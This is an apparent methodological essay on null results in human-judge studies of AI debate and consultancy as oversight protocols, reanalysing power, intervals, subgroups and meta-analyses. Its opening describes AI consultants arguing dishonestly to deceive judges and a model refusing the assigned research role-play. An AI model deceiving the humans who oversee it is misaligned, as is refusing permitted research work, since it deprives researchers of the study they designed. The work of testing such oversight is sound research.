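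Judges of consultancies were right 95% of the time, so no protocol could have gained more than 5 points over that observed baseline. The combined interval seems to exclude gains above 7 points, but that limit comes almost entirely from the ceiling and is no evidence of whether debate helps against a convincing liar.

The write-up does not call the pilots a negative result for debate, because the models failed to simulate what the researchers wanted to study, which was AI systems that can exploit people who know less than they do. The researchers had planned to use low accuracy in consultancy as a sign that the simulation worked, but the dishonest models argued badly. One consultant claimed that 14 is less than 5, and another defended a wrong output by appealing to the program's "abstract" and "metaphorical" logic. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the prompt suggested misleading anyone, and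 on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct side. On harder questions, the honest models also made too many mistakes. Even a thousand judgments per condition would not have fixed this, because they would only have given a more precise measure of how people respond to dishonest models that argue badly.

The accuracy figures alone are weak evidence even that the consultants couldn't deceive. The average confidence figures imply that only five consultants in the first pilot and two in the second argued for a wrong answer. None of the seven fooled the judge, but the 95% interval for their success rate extends to 41%, which includes the 40% that human consultants achieved in 2023. The transcripts and refusals are much better evidence of the problem. Elasky and Nakasako have since reported another null result comparing debate with consultancy, using AI judges on programming and abstract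 reasoning tasks.

Requiring that consultants be able to deceive is sensible, but the requirement should apply to every study. In the 2023 study with the null result, judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, so even with a narrower interval the result would be weak evidence about debate against capable liars. The requirement can also bias the comparison in favor of debate. If researchers continue only when consultancy accuracy is low, some of the settings they keep will have scored low by chance, making debate look better than it is. They can avoid this by testing the consultants in a pilot and excluding those sessions from the final comparison.

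## Human studies of 2025 and 2026: larger samples and the nulls inside them

The main results of 2023 and 2024 came from 19 and 21 people. From 2025, researchers recruited many more, mostly through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. Recchia and colleagues tested 192 people in one experiment and 106 in another, and Carro and colleagues analysed decisions by 507 people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people read a debate about the culprit in a story and earned a 50-cent bonus for choosing the right side. The researchers kept 369 of 400 submissions, excluding people who failed a question about the story or read implausibly fast.

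Clustering by judge matters less when there are more judges, and it disappears when each person judges only one debate. But comparisons can still be imprecise in a large study, because researchers divide the participants among conditions and often again among types of judge. If researchers split 369 people evenly between two protocols, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy is about 10 points. With four protocols, the margin for the difference between any two is about 14 points.

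### Showing people both arguments

Recchia and colleagues' first experiment compared two ways of consulting GPT-3.5. The 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question, talked to the model and then answered again. Before the conversation, half also read the model's arguments for both answers, which is similar to a one-turn debate. The researchers preregistered the study, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data.

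Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 2.9 points for the difference, so the 4-point gain has a 95% interval from −2 to +10. Recchia and colleagues report "no overall advantage", which fairly describes the significance tests, but the data are compatible with a useful gain. Deference would have scored 75%, 6 points above the accuracy without the arguments, and the interval includes a gain of that size.

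The sample was too small to compare the two groups reliably. The planned 85% power applied only to comparing all participants with the model. With 96 people in each group, the power to detect an effect of the same size, about 4 points, is about 28%. The true gain would have to be about 8 points for the comparison to have 80% power.

The preregistered hypothesis was about improvement, not final accuracy, but the published test appears to use the wrong number. The reported coefficient, −0.12 in log-odds with p = 0.43, matches the difference between the groups before they had seen anything from the model. It implies that the people who later saw the arguments started at about 53% and the others at 56%, which fits the reported average of 55%. Accuracy therefore rose by about 20 points with the arguments and 13 without. The 7-point difference has an interval of roughly −3 to +17 if we treat all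 the answers as independent. The result is still null, but it favours the arguments more than the published coefficient suggests.

The comparison with the model was more conclusive. Recchia and colleagues had predicted that people working with the model would be right more often than the model alone. Instead, these people were right 71% of the time and the model 75% (p = 0.007, with an interval of 1 to 7 points for the difference), so on average their efforts to check the model made the answers worse.

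### The gain when the model was wrong

In an exploratory analysis, the people who saw both arguments were significantly more accurate on questions where the model's direct answer was wrong (p < 0.001). Each participant had one such question, so each group made 96 judgments, and 72 of the 192 were correct. For an ordinary test of two proportions to give p < 0.001, the groups must have differed by at least 23 percentage points, for example 47 correct answers against 25.

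A difference that large on a quarter of the questions would by itself raise overall accuracy by almost 6 points. The overall gain was only about 4, so the people who saw the arguments probably did about 2 points worse on the questions where the model was right. Recchia and colleagues write that they did not find a trade-off like this, which Kenton and colleagues had seen with AI judges. But the interval for the implied change in accuracy on those questions runs from about −9 to +4 points, so their data can't rule one out.

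Seeing both arguments may simply have made people less trusting. They moved less towards the model's answer than the others did, and the preregistered test of whether the arguments helped them tell its right answers from its wrong ones was not significant (p = 0.48). Their stated probabilities were also less accurate overall (p = 0.006), probably because trusting a model that is right 75% of the time usually makes such estimates more accurate. General distrust helps less as the model becomes more accurate, and it hurts when the model is nearly always right.

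Some of the 72 correct answers don't show successful checking, either. In 20 cases, the model supported the right answer, so the participant only had to agree. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several questions, or both. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a competent liar.

### A precise null that depends on deference

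The second experiment was much more precise. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and its reasoning. Half also saw research questions from GPT-4 that might help them check the answer.

Average accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it (p = 0.19). With about 53 people per group, the published standard deviations give an interval of about −3 to +1 points for the gain from the list. The researchers had planned for 90% power to detect a gain of 8 points, and this interval excludes a gain of even 2. But everyone answered the same questions, so if the true gain varied between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, the interval would widen to about −6 to +4. Even the wider interval excludes a gain of 5 points, so the null is informative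 for anyone who needs a gain at least that large.

However, this null result is more informative about people who defer to the model than about judges who would really check its answers. If each person had decided 48 questions independently with 74% accuracy, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 6 points by chance alone. In the group without the list, the standard deviation was only 4, probably because anyone who accepts all of the model's answers gets exactly 75%. The interval is therefore narrow partly because few people departed far from the model's answers. After their research, people in both groups were also more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. The lists were also poor, since experts considered only about 40% of the questions on them likely to help.

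Ten other people did the same research without any AI answer. They averaged 73%, which Recchia and colleagues call "comparable" to the main groups. But the standard deviation of their scores was 12 points, and the interval for their difference from the group that saw only the model's answer runs from about −10 to +8 points. Two of the ten scored higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. This null is weak evidence about whether seeing the model's answer helps or hurts, especially as the researchers did not assign people to this group at random.

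The experiment also shows how a mixed model can overstate the evidence. In the preregistered test, which used one score per person, the lists reduced the improvement in log-odds by 0.17 (p = 0.09). A mixed model estimated almost the same effect, −0.16, but with p = 0.010. The larger p-value is more credible because the mixed model allowed people to differ in overall accuracy but not in how much they improved, which made its standard error 0.060 instead of about 0.094.

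### "Significant here but not there"

Researchers who study several groups can be tempted to test each one separately and conclude that an effect exists only where it is significant. Gelman and Stern explained this error in their 2006 paper, *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" Is Not Itself Statistically Significant*. In their example, one study estimates an effect of 25 and another estimates 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first estimate is clearly significant and the second isn't close. Yet the estimates differ by 15, with a standard error of about 14, so the data give little reason to think that the true effects differ. The difference between the effects needs its own interval, as it did with human and AI experts in the 2023 study.

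*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate works on people with strong prior beliefs. The study recruited 34 judges who held mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of them. The judges assessed factual claims about the disease before and after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one consultant. Across 448 sessions of each kind, final accuracy was 70.1% with debate and 60.0% with consultancy. The 10-point gain has an interval of about +4 to +16 points. An intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.026 for judges would widen that interval by less than a tenth.

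Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges (232 debates and 227 consultancies, p < 0.01) and 4.7 points for sceptical judges (216 and 221). The p-value for sceptical judges is reported as 0.2 in the text but as < 0.01 in a figure caption, and the usual test for two proportions gives 0.3. These results don't establish that debate helps mainstream judges more than sceptical ones, because the interval for the 10.5-point difference between the two advantages runs from −2 to +23.

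Rahman and colleagues ran the right test, a mixed model that estimates the difference between the groups. It gives an odds ratio of 1.55, with an interval of 0.87 to 2.74 (p = 0.13). They write cautiously that debate "may equalize performance", but in the heading of the same passage they state as fact that it does. In the abstract, they also present the 4.7-point advantage for sceptical judges as evidence that debate helps them, though the data are compatible with a loss of 4 points.

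The abstract's emphasis on mainstream judges is also misleading because debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. The groups differed in their response to consultancy, which left mainstream judges 7 points less accurate than before and sceptical judges 5 points more accurate. If the subgroup difference is real, researchers should try to explain why one-sided advice misled mainstream judges. The abstract of the published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and puts debate's overall advantage at 4 to 10 points, so the COVID-19 result is at the top of that range.

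Subgroup comparisons need much larger samples than the main comparison. When researchers split a study into equal halves, each half has about 1.4 times the standard error of the whole, and the difference between the halves has twice the standard error. In this study, the standard errors were 3.2 points for debate's overall gain and 6.3 for the difference in gain between the belief groups. For 80% power to detect a true difference of 10.5 points, Rahman and colleagues would have needed about 1,280 sessions per protocol instead of 448.

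The table shows three pairs of results from these studies in which one is significant and the other is not:

| What the researchers measured | First result | Second result | Difference and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues: people's accuracy minus the model's, without and with both arguments | −6 points (p = 0.003) | −2 points (p = 0.37) | 4 points (−2 to +10) |
| Rahman and colleagues: debate's gain over consultancy, for mainstream and sceptical judges | +15.2 points (p < 0.01) | +4.7 points (p = 0.2) | 10.5 points (−2 to +23) |
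| Carro and colleagues: change in accuracy after debate and after consultancy | +16.3 points (p = 0.028) | −2.5 points (p = 1.0) | 18.8 points (+2 to +36) |

Only in the last row does the interval for the difference exclude zero.

Recchia and colleagues ran their second experiment in two waves, and the research lists reduced accuracy significantly in the first wave but not in the second. They suggest that better incentives and instructions may have removed the harm in the second wave, but acknowledge that this wave was also smaller (39 people instead of 67). Comparing the waves directly gives p-values of roughly 0.08 for accuracy and 0.15 for the two measures based on log-odds, so it's unclear whether the effect changed between waves.

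### Reanalysing an earlier success

The same error affects Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis of *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. In that 2022 paper, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues reported that people who chatted with an unreliable model were more accurate than either the model or people working alone, both on MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, and on QuALITY. Recchia and colleagues suspected that participants had simply answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model otherwise, a strategy that would stop helping once models knew everything their judges knew.

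They found that longer conversations on MMLU were associated with wrong answers. In the original data, participants averaged 4.5 turns when they were right and 5.6 when they were wrong (p = 0.013), and a replication showed a larger gap. They found no significant relationship on QuALITY and concluded that the pattern depends on the task. But in the replication, each extra turn multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.85 on MMLU (p < 0.001) and by 0.87 on QuALITY (p = 0.16). The QuALITY result isn't significant, mostly because conversation length varied much less on that task. The two tasks looked less alike in the original data, but the difference between them wasn't significant (p of about 0.4).

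The relationship on MMLU is convincing, but its explanation is less certain. People probably talk for longer about questions they find hard, and they would get more of those wrong under any strategy. The analysis also treats about 400 conversations per dataset as independent, although the same people took part in many of them. Recchia and colleagues say only that selective deference may explain some of the success, which is as much as the data support. Their first experiment didn't show the same pattern.

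### Debate and consultancy before and after

Carro and colleagues gave each person a single case to judge, with Claude Opus 4.5 playing the experts. Participants chose between two statements, then read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again, so only changes of mind affect the accuracy gain:

| Protocol | Judges | Accuracy before and after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Gain and 95% interval |
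|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% to 57.6% | 19 | 4 | +16.3 points (+7 to +26) |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% to 48.8% | 16 | 18 | −2.5 points (−17 to +12) |

The improvement in accuracy after debate is significant even after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy "whereas consultancy does not", which is much firmer than their consultancy result supports. That null result is uninformative because it is compatible with a gain of 12 points.

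Testing whether debate did better than consultancy requires comparing the two directly. The change in judges' accuracy was 18.8 points higher with debate (p = 0.03, uncorrected for other tests), but their final accuracy was only 8.9 points higher, with an interval from −6 to +24 (p = 0.24). The two gaps differ because judges in the debate group started 10 points lower. More of them held a false general belief about the topic (49%, compared with 40% in the consultancy group), and some may have made unlucky first guesses. People who guess unluckily at first tend to do better on a second try, whatever they read in between.

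A fairer comparison adjusts for whether each judge's first answer was right. If both groups had started with the same share of right answers, debate's advantage would be about 12 points, with an interval of −1 to +26 (p = 0.08). The three analyses of the same 172 people give p-values of 0.03, 0.08 and 0.24. All three favour debate, but the evidence is much weaker than the contrast between a significant result and a null suggests.

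Debate and consultancy also seem to have been run as separate surveys. Carro and colleagues changed the pay during the study, and it averaged £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy. The two groups of participants may have differed in ways that no interval accounts for.

### Keeping right answers or correcting wrong ones

Both Carro and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues recorded judges' answers before and after each protocol, which makes it possible to see where debate's advantage came from. The counts for the COVID-19 study follow from its published percentages:

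| Study and protocol | Right first answers kept | Wrong first answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 240 of 283 (85%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 190 of 275 (69%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 34 of 38 (89%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 23 of 41 (56%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

In both studies, judges were much more likely to keep a right answer after a debate than after a consultancy, but no more likely to correct a wrong one. Despite its title, Carro and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* found that consultancy corrected a slightly larger share of wrong answers than debate did.

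Here, too, one effect could be significant and the other not even if the two don't really differ, so they need a direct comparison. In the COVID-19 data, debate's advantage was 16 points larger for keeping right answers than for correcting wrong ones (p = 0.01). In Carro and colleagues' data it was 39 points larger (p = 0.004). These tests were unplanned and treat sessions as independent, but the pattern appears in two separate studies. The null results for correcting wrong answers are imprecise. The interval in the larger study runs from −11 to +10 points, so debate might still correct somewhat more mistakes than consultancy.

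A likely reason is that a lone consultant persuades people whether it is right or wrong. With a consultant arguing for the correct answer, judges in the COVID-19 study ended up right 84% of the time. With one arguing for the wrong answer, they were right 37% of the time. Debate's advantage therefore depends heavily on consultants being wrong half the time. If the consultants had instead been right on 75% of claims, and judges had reacted in the same way, accuracy would have been

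$$0.75 \times 84\% + 0.25 \times 37\% \approx 72\%,$$

slightly above the 70% that judges reached with debate. This is only a rough estimate of how open consultancy would do, because people might trust an adviser more if they knew it had chosen its own side. But it fits Recchia and colleagues' remark in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model as the consultant.

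### Beliefs, group discussion and transfer to new questions

Carro and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an interaction between protocol and prior belief, meaning that debate's effect depends on what people already believed. They assumed a "medium" effect, which gave a minimum of 200 people across ten groups. That effect is very large when answers are simply right or wrong, because with two protocols and two types of judge, the accuracy gain from one protocol over the other would differ by about 50 percentage points between the types of judge.

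The belief subgroups are too small to support firm conclusions. Judges with a false general belief improved by 24 points after debate and those with a true one by 9, but the interval for the difference runs from −3 to +35. Compared with consultancy, debate's advantage was 17 points larger for people with false beliefs, with an interval from −18 to +52. Rahman and colleagues instead estimate a larger advantage for people with mainstream beliefs. Neither study shows that prior belief changes how well debate works, so there is no conflict to explain yet. Carro and colleagues sensibly call their own subgroup pattern descriptive. They are less careful about confidence, claiming in a heading that less confident judges benefit more although none of the tests was significant.

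They also tested whether judges do better if they discuss the debate afterwards, which is one of the UK AI Security Institute's suggestions for improving debate. In small groups of people, 6 of 127 judges switched to the right answer during the discussion and 7 switched away from it. That is a change of −0.8 points, with an interval of about −6 to +5, or −9 to +7 if judges in the same chat room influenced each other enough to double the variance. This is one of the more informative nulls in the study because so few people changed their minds, but it applies only to text chats of three to ten minutes. When one person instead discussed the debate with two AI models, the interval was about −4 to +10, so a useful gain is still possible.

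The study's weakest conclusion is that debate's benefit transfers to related questions. Some judges read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, a judge might read about American policy on supersonic passenger flights and then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. If debate corrects a general misconception, it should help with the second question too. Final accuracy in this group of 89 people was 58.4%, almost the same as the 57.6% among judges who answered the debated question. Carro and colleagues inferred transfer from this similarity.

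But the data are compatible with both full transfer and no transfer. The interval for the difference, −15.0 to +13.3 points, allows a loss large enough to put accuracy on the new question below 50%, which would mean that no benefit transferred. The more direct evidence is also inconclusive. The interval for accuracy on the new questions is 49% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was about 8 points higher than on the questions people had answered before the debate, with an interval of roughly −4 to +20.

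To claim transfer, the researchers would need a non-inferiority test with a margin small enough to preserve some of the benefit. Debate improved accuracy by about 16 points on the original question, so a margin of 8 points would preserve half of that. If accuracy is truly the same on both kinds of question, such a test needs about 470 judges in each group for 80% power, roughly five times as many as the study had.

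## Reporting a null, combining several, and deciding how far to change one's mind

Most of the null results in studies of human judges are inconclusive, but an inconclusive result is still evidence and should change a reader's beliefs a little. How much depends mainly on the study's power. If debate raises accuracy by a stated amount, the probability of a null result is 1 − power. If debate has no effect, the probability is 1 − α, where α is the false positive rate, usually 0.05. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, recommends writing Bayes' rule in terms of odds: multiply the odds before the study by how much more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under the other. For a null result, this gives

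$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-\text{power}}{1-\alpha}.$$

A study with 200 independent judgments per condition and a baseline of 75% has 71% power to detect a 10-point gain. If a reader thinks debate either adds 10 points or does nothing, with equal probability, a null result multiplies the odds of a gain by 0.29/0.95, or about 0.3, and the probability of a gain falls from 50% to 23%. If the possible gain is 5 points instead, the power is only 22%, so the factor is 0.82 and the probability falls to 45%. With 95% power, the factor would be about 0.05 and the probability would fall to 5%.

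The same null result is therefore fairly good evidence against a 10-point gain and almost none against a 5-point gain. Someone who starts with equal probabilities for gains of 0, 5 and 10 points should end up with 47%, 39% and 14%, so their probability that debate helps at all falls only from 67% to 53%.

The calculation needs the study's power after allowing for clustering. A design effect of 1.49 lowers the power to detect a 10-point gain from 71% to 54%, which raises the factor from 0.3 to 0.48. The starting odds are a matter of judgement, but people who disagree about them should still apply the same factor. With a factor of 0.3, an enthusiast who was 90% confident of the gain drops to 73%, and a sceptic drops from 10% to 3%.

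*Rejection odds and rejection ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2016) explains that a significant result multiplies the odds that an effect exists by power/α. At the 5% level that factor can't exceed 20, whereas a null result from a study with 99% power divides the odds by 95. This supports the argument of *On Statistical Non-Significance* (2018) that with large datasets a null can be more informative than a rejection. Most judge studies, however, have very low power. At 22% power, a significant result multiplies the odds by 4.4 and a null divides them by only 1.2.

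### What the yes-or-no summary leaves out

Bayarri and colleagues point out that their formula is correct only for someone who knows that the result was significant and nothing else. The same is true of the formula for nulls. A reader who knows the observed gain $\hat\theta$ and its standard error can compare a true gain of $\theta_1$ with zero directly, using a normal approximation:

$$\text{factor} = \exp\left[\frac{\theta_1(2\hat\theta-\theta_1)}{2\,\text{SE}^2}\right].$$

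The table applies this to three null results with the naive standard error of 4.24 points:

| What the reader knows | 95% interval | Factor for a 5-point gain | Factor for a 10-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the result was not significant | Unknown | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Observed gain of −3 points | −11.3 to +5.3 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Observed gain of +3 points | −5.3 to +11.3 | 1.15 | 0.33 |
| Observed gain of +7 points | −1.3 to +15.3 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

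The last result is not significant (p = 0.10), yet it triples the odds that debate adds 10 points rather than nothing. A reader who knows only that the result was null would lower those odds instead. A result raises the odds of a given gain over no gain whenever the observed gain is more than half that size. The interval is also more useful because readers can use it to assess any possible gain, without having to pick one alternative to zero.

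### Pooling small studies

Likelihood ratios from independent studies multiply. In an example from *Too True to be Bad*, each study has 80% power, so a significant result multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 16, and a null divides them by 4.75. Two significant results and one null therefore multiply the odds by about 54. Mixed results are normal even when an effect is real, since three such studies would all reach significance only about half the time.

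When several studies report null results, combining their estimates is much better than counting how many were non-significant. *Replication of null results* argues against treating a second non-significant result as confirmation of the first, because both studies may be underpowered.

In a *random-effects meta-analysis*, each study $i$ has its own true gain, and these true gains vary around an average with standard deviation $\tau$. The pooled estimate weights each observed gain $\hat\theta_i$ by its precision:

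$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum w_i\hat\theta_i}{\sum w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\text{SE}_i^2+\tau^2}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum w_i}}.$$

When every study has the same standard error, a simple estimate of $\tau^2$ is the variance of the observed gains minus the squared standard error, or zero if the difference is negative.

The invented study found a 3-point gain, with a corrected standard error of 5.18 points. Suppose two other teams repeat it at the same size. In each row below, all three results are null, and none rules out both a 10-point gain and a 10-point loss.

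| Gains in the three studies | Estimated $\tau$ | Pooled gain | 95% interval | Conclusion for a margin of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3, −3, +6 | 0 | +2 | −3.9 to +7.9 | No difference large enough to matter |
| +3, +8, +10 | 0 | +7 | +1.1 to +12.9 | Debate helps, but perhaps not enough |
| +3, −7, +10 | 6.8 | +2 | −7.7 to +11.7 | Inconclusive |

In the second row, three null results together are evidence of an effect. Multiplying the yes-or-no factors would divide the odds of a 10-point gain by about nine, but using the actual gains multiplies those odds by about nine.

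The first and third rows have the same average, but the third has a wider interval because its results vary more than they usually would by chance. If the pooled model is right, the true gain in a new setting could be anywhere from about −14 to +18 points.

All of these intervals are optimistic, because three studies are too few to estimate reliably how much the true gain varies between studies. The Knapp–Hartung adjustment, a common remedy, uses a *t* distribution with a multiplier of 4.30 for three studies. It widens the first interval to −9.4 to +13.4 and the second to −2.0 to +16.0, so neither conclusion holds. The narrower intervals are defensible if the teams used the same protocol and drew judges and questions from the same pools, since there is then little reason for the true gain to vary. In that case, the three studies can be treated as one study with 600 judgments per condition.

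### When the average describes nothing

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments on people working with AI, measured as Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with an interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The same experiments show a benefit or a loss depending on the baseline. If a meta-analysis of debate mixed comparisons against unaided judges, consultancy and open consultancy, its pooled result would likewise depend on the mix of baselines.

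The average loss of 0.23 also combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One experiment in the collection used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, 4 points worse than the AI alone. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, 9 points better than people alone. The average of these two differences, +2.5 points, does not predict the result for either task.

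Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation in the comparison with the better performer comes from real differences between effects rather than sampling error. With so much variation, even a precise average near zero would not show that a protocol has no effect. Replication Index makes the same point about psychology: substantial positive and negative effects can cancel out in the average.

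Debate studies are worth pooling when they share a baseline, give judges the same access to the source text and use experts of similar skill. The single-turn study compared arguments with a baseline of extracts alone and found a difference of about −3 points, while Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy and found a difference of +10. Because the baselines differ, an average of the two results would not estimate the effect against either one.

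In most respects, Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis is a good model. They preregistered their criteria, accounted for experiments that contributed several effect sizes, and checked that no single experiment or paper was responsible for the result. But they weighted effects by the variation between participants and did not account for the number of items. Some experiments tested people on 500 images and others on 15, so the intervals for the experiments with few images were probably too narrow.

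Their treatment of null results is less careful. They found no significant effect of showing people the AI's explanations or confidence, concluded that these factors "do not impact" performance, and suggested that researchers de-emphasize them. Yet when a gain on creative tasks was not significant, they attributed this to the small sample. They also recommended more research on dividing the work between people and AI, although that factor was not significant either. An interval for each factor would have shown which nulls were informative.

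A larger analysis has since complicated the advice about explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code studies of generative AI, and by October 2026 had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The main pattern was the same, with g = 0.53 compared with people alone and g = −0.35 compared with the better performer, but explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). That result is exploratory and concerns newer AI systems, so it doesn't prove that the earlier null was a false negative, though it shows the risk of redirecting research because of a null reported without an interval.

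### The nulls that never appear

A pooled estimate can also be wrong because studies are missing from it. Mehler, Edelsbrunner and Matić describe publishing mainly significant findings as a key reason for failed replications in psychology. In oversight research, the nulls most likely to go unreported are those from small pilots, which a team can always blame on the set-up, and those from secondary comparisons in papers with a positive main result. A null reported only as "not significant" is almost as useless for pooling as an unpublished one. Vaccaro and colleagues had to leave out experiments when the paper lacked the necessary numbers and its authors didn't reply.

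Suppose debate truly adds 5 points, and many teams run studies with 200 independent judgments per condition. The significant results will average about 10.6 points and the nulls about 3.4. If teams publish every significant result but only a quarter of the nulls, the published average will be about 7.2 points. Adding more studies selected in this way narrows the interval but leaves the estimate about 2 points too high.

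Meta-analysts look for missing studies with *Egger's test*, which checks whether less precise studies report larger effects. In both of their analyses, Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern when they compared human-AI combinations with people alone, but not when they compared them with the better of people alone and AI alone. They suggest that researchers and journals care more about whether AI helps people than about whether the combination beats both. Selection probably affects whichever comparison researchers and journals consider the main one, which for debate has usually been the comparison with consultancy.

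A non-significant Egger's test is also a null result and should be reported with an interval. For the comparison with the better performer, the 2024 estimate was −0.67, with an interval from −2.39 to +1.04. This interval excludes the 1.96 estimated for the other comparison, but not a weaker bias. With only a handful of debate studies, the test would show very little.

Preregistration helps because it leaves a public record of planned studies and comparisons, so others can notice when a result is missing. With a *registered report*, before the researchers collect data, a journal reviews the question and methods and agrees in principle to publish the study. This removes most of the incentive to hide a null, and reviewers can object to a small sample while there is still time to enlarge it.

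Registration is much less useful for a null result if it omits the margin. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Reinaud, Mavoungou and colleagues, 2025) found that only 3.0% of medical non-inferiority trials completed between 2010 and 2015 gave their margin at registration, compared with 9.2% of those registered in 2022 and 2023. Of the published reports from the earlier group, 94% stated a margin but only 41% justified it. If a margin is neither registered nor justified, readers can't tell whether the researchers widened it after seeing the data.

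The plan should also specify a fallback in case the main analysis fails. Recchia and colleagues preregistered mixed models with random effects for participants and questions. Some of these models did not converge, including the one estimating how showing both arguments affected accuracy. They reported this openly, along with simpler models that omitted both random effects and so ignored clustering. A fallback that accounts for clustering, such as analysing one score per judge, would have been better.

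### Wording for each verdict

Overstated nulls are common in economics too. Fitzgerald's *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* reanalysed 135 null claims from leading journals. Between 36% and 63% of the estimates behind the average claim failed even lenient equivalence tests.

*Two Kinds of Nothing* (Tan, 2026) proposes that every null claim state which effects the data rule out, in the units of the decision. It also describes *split verdicts*, in which an interval excludes a harm that would matter but not a benefit that would, or the reverse. The table gives a poor and a better sentence for each verdict, using a margin of 10 points and the invented results from the earlier comparison of equivalence and significance tests. The last result is a split verdict.

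| Invented result | Poor version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 80% | "Debate significantly improves human judgment." | "Debate raised accuracy by 20 points (95% interval 14 to 26), more than the 10 points we had set as worthwhile." |
| 75% to 79% | "Debate significantly improves accuracy (p = 0.007)." | "Debate raised accuracy by 4 points (95% interval 1 to 7). We can rule out a gain of 10 points." |
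| 75% to 76% | "Debate has no effect on accuracy." | "Accuracy differed by 1 point (90% interval −4 to +6). We can rule out differences of 10 points in either direction, but not smaller ones." |
| 75% to 78% | "Debate did not improve accuracy (p = 0.56)." | "We can't tell whether debate helps enough to matter. The estimate was +3 points (95% interval −7 to +13), which excludes a 10-point loss but not a 10-point gain." |

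The better version of the last result belongs in the abstract as well as the results section, because many readers see only the abstract. A title such as "Debate does not help" would be false for the second result and unsupported for the last two.

### What the report should contain

Medical researchers already have a standard for this. CONSORT is a checklist for reporting randomized trials, and it has an extension for non-inferiority and equivalence trials. The extension first appeared in 2006, and its developers updated it to match the 2010 checklist. ECRIN's *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a page from a European clinical research network, recommends using such extensions alongside the 2025 revision. A study of human judges could adopt most of it. For a null result, readers need at least:

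- The margin, the reason for it and when the researchers chose it. Tan suggests stating it with the description of the data, before any results, and defending it in the discussion.
- The number of judges, questions, transcripts and judgments in each condition, with correct and total answers for each judge and each question. Ideally, the researchers release every judgment with anonymous labels for its judge, question and transcript, so that others can recalculate the interval and pool the study with later ones.
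- The accuracy gain in percentage points and its interval, for null results as well as significant ones.
- The method of accounting for clustering, and any change to it after the planned model failed.
- Every planned comparison, whatever its result, and a clear label on the unplanned ones.
- The original power calculation and the gain it assumed. According to *Dealing with the positive publication bias*, only 30% of negative studies in prominent medical journals reported a calculation of power or sample size.

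In *CONSORT 2025 editable checklist*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) also ask for the number of people assigned to each group, the number analysed, and the reasons for any exclusions. These figures would reveal uneven exclusions that could hide a real gain. Another item covers whether the researchers delivered the treatment as intended. In a debate study, that means reporting how often dishonest experts persuaded judges, whether AI experts refused to argue for a wrong answer, and whether judges read the arguments. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether debate failed to help the judges or was not carried out properly.

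### Precision and scope

Even a perfect interval applies only to the kinds of judges and questions in the study, under the protocol used. Collecting more judgments makes the estimate for that setting more precise, but doesn't show what would happen with better debaters, longer exchanges or harder questions. Recchia and colleagues similarly concluded from their own results that an approach that looks promising in one setting may fail in another.

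The formula for updating on a null can include this limit. Let $q$ be the probability that the tested version would work if debate is a sound idea, meaning that some practical version of it helps human judges. If no version works when the idea is unsound, a null multiplies the odds that the idea is sound by

$$(1-q) + q\,\frac{1-\text{power}}{1-\alpha}.$$

Suppose a reader starts with a 50% probability that the general idea is sound, and thinks that a sound idea would have had a 40% chance of working in this version. A null from a study with 54% power lowers the probability that the idea is sound to 44%, a null with 95% power lowers it to 38%, and a null with perfect power lowers it only to 37.5%. After a precise null, researchers who care about the general idea will learn more by changing the debaters, the questions or the judge's access to the text than by recruiting more judges for the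 same experiment. After an imprecise null, they first need more data, because they don't yet know whether this version failed.

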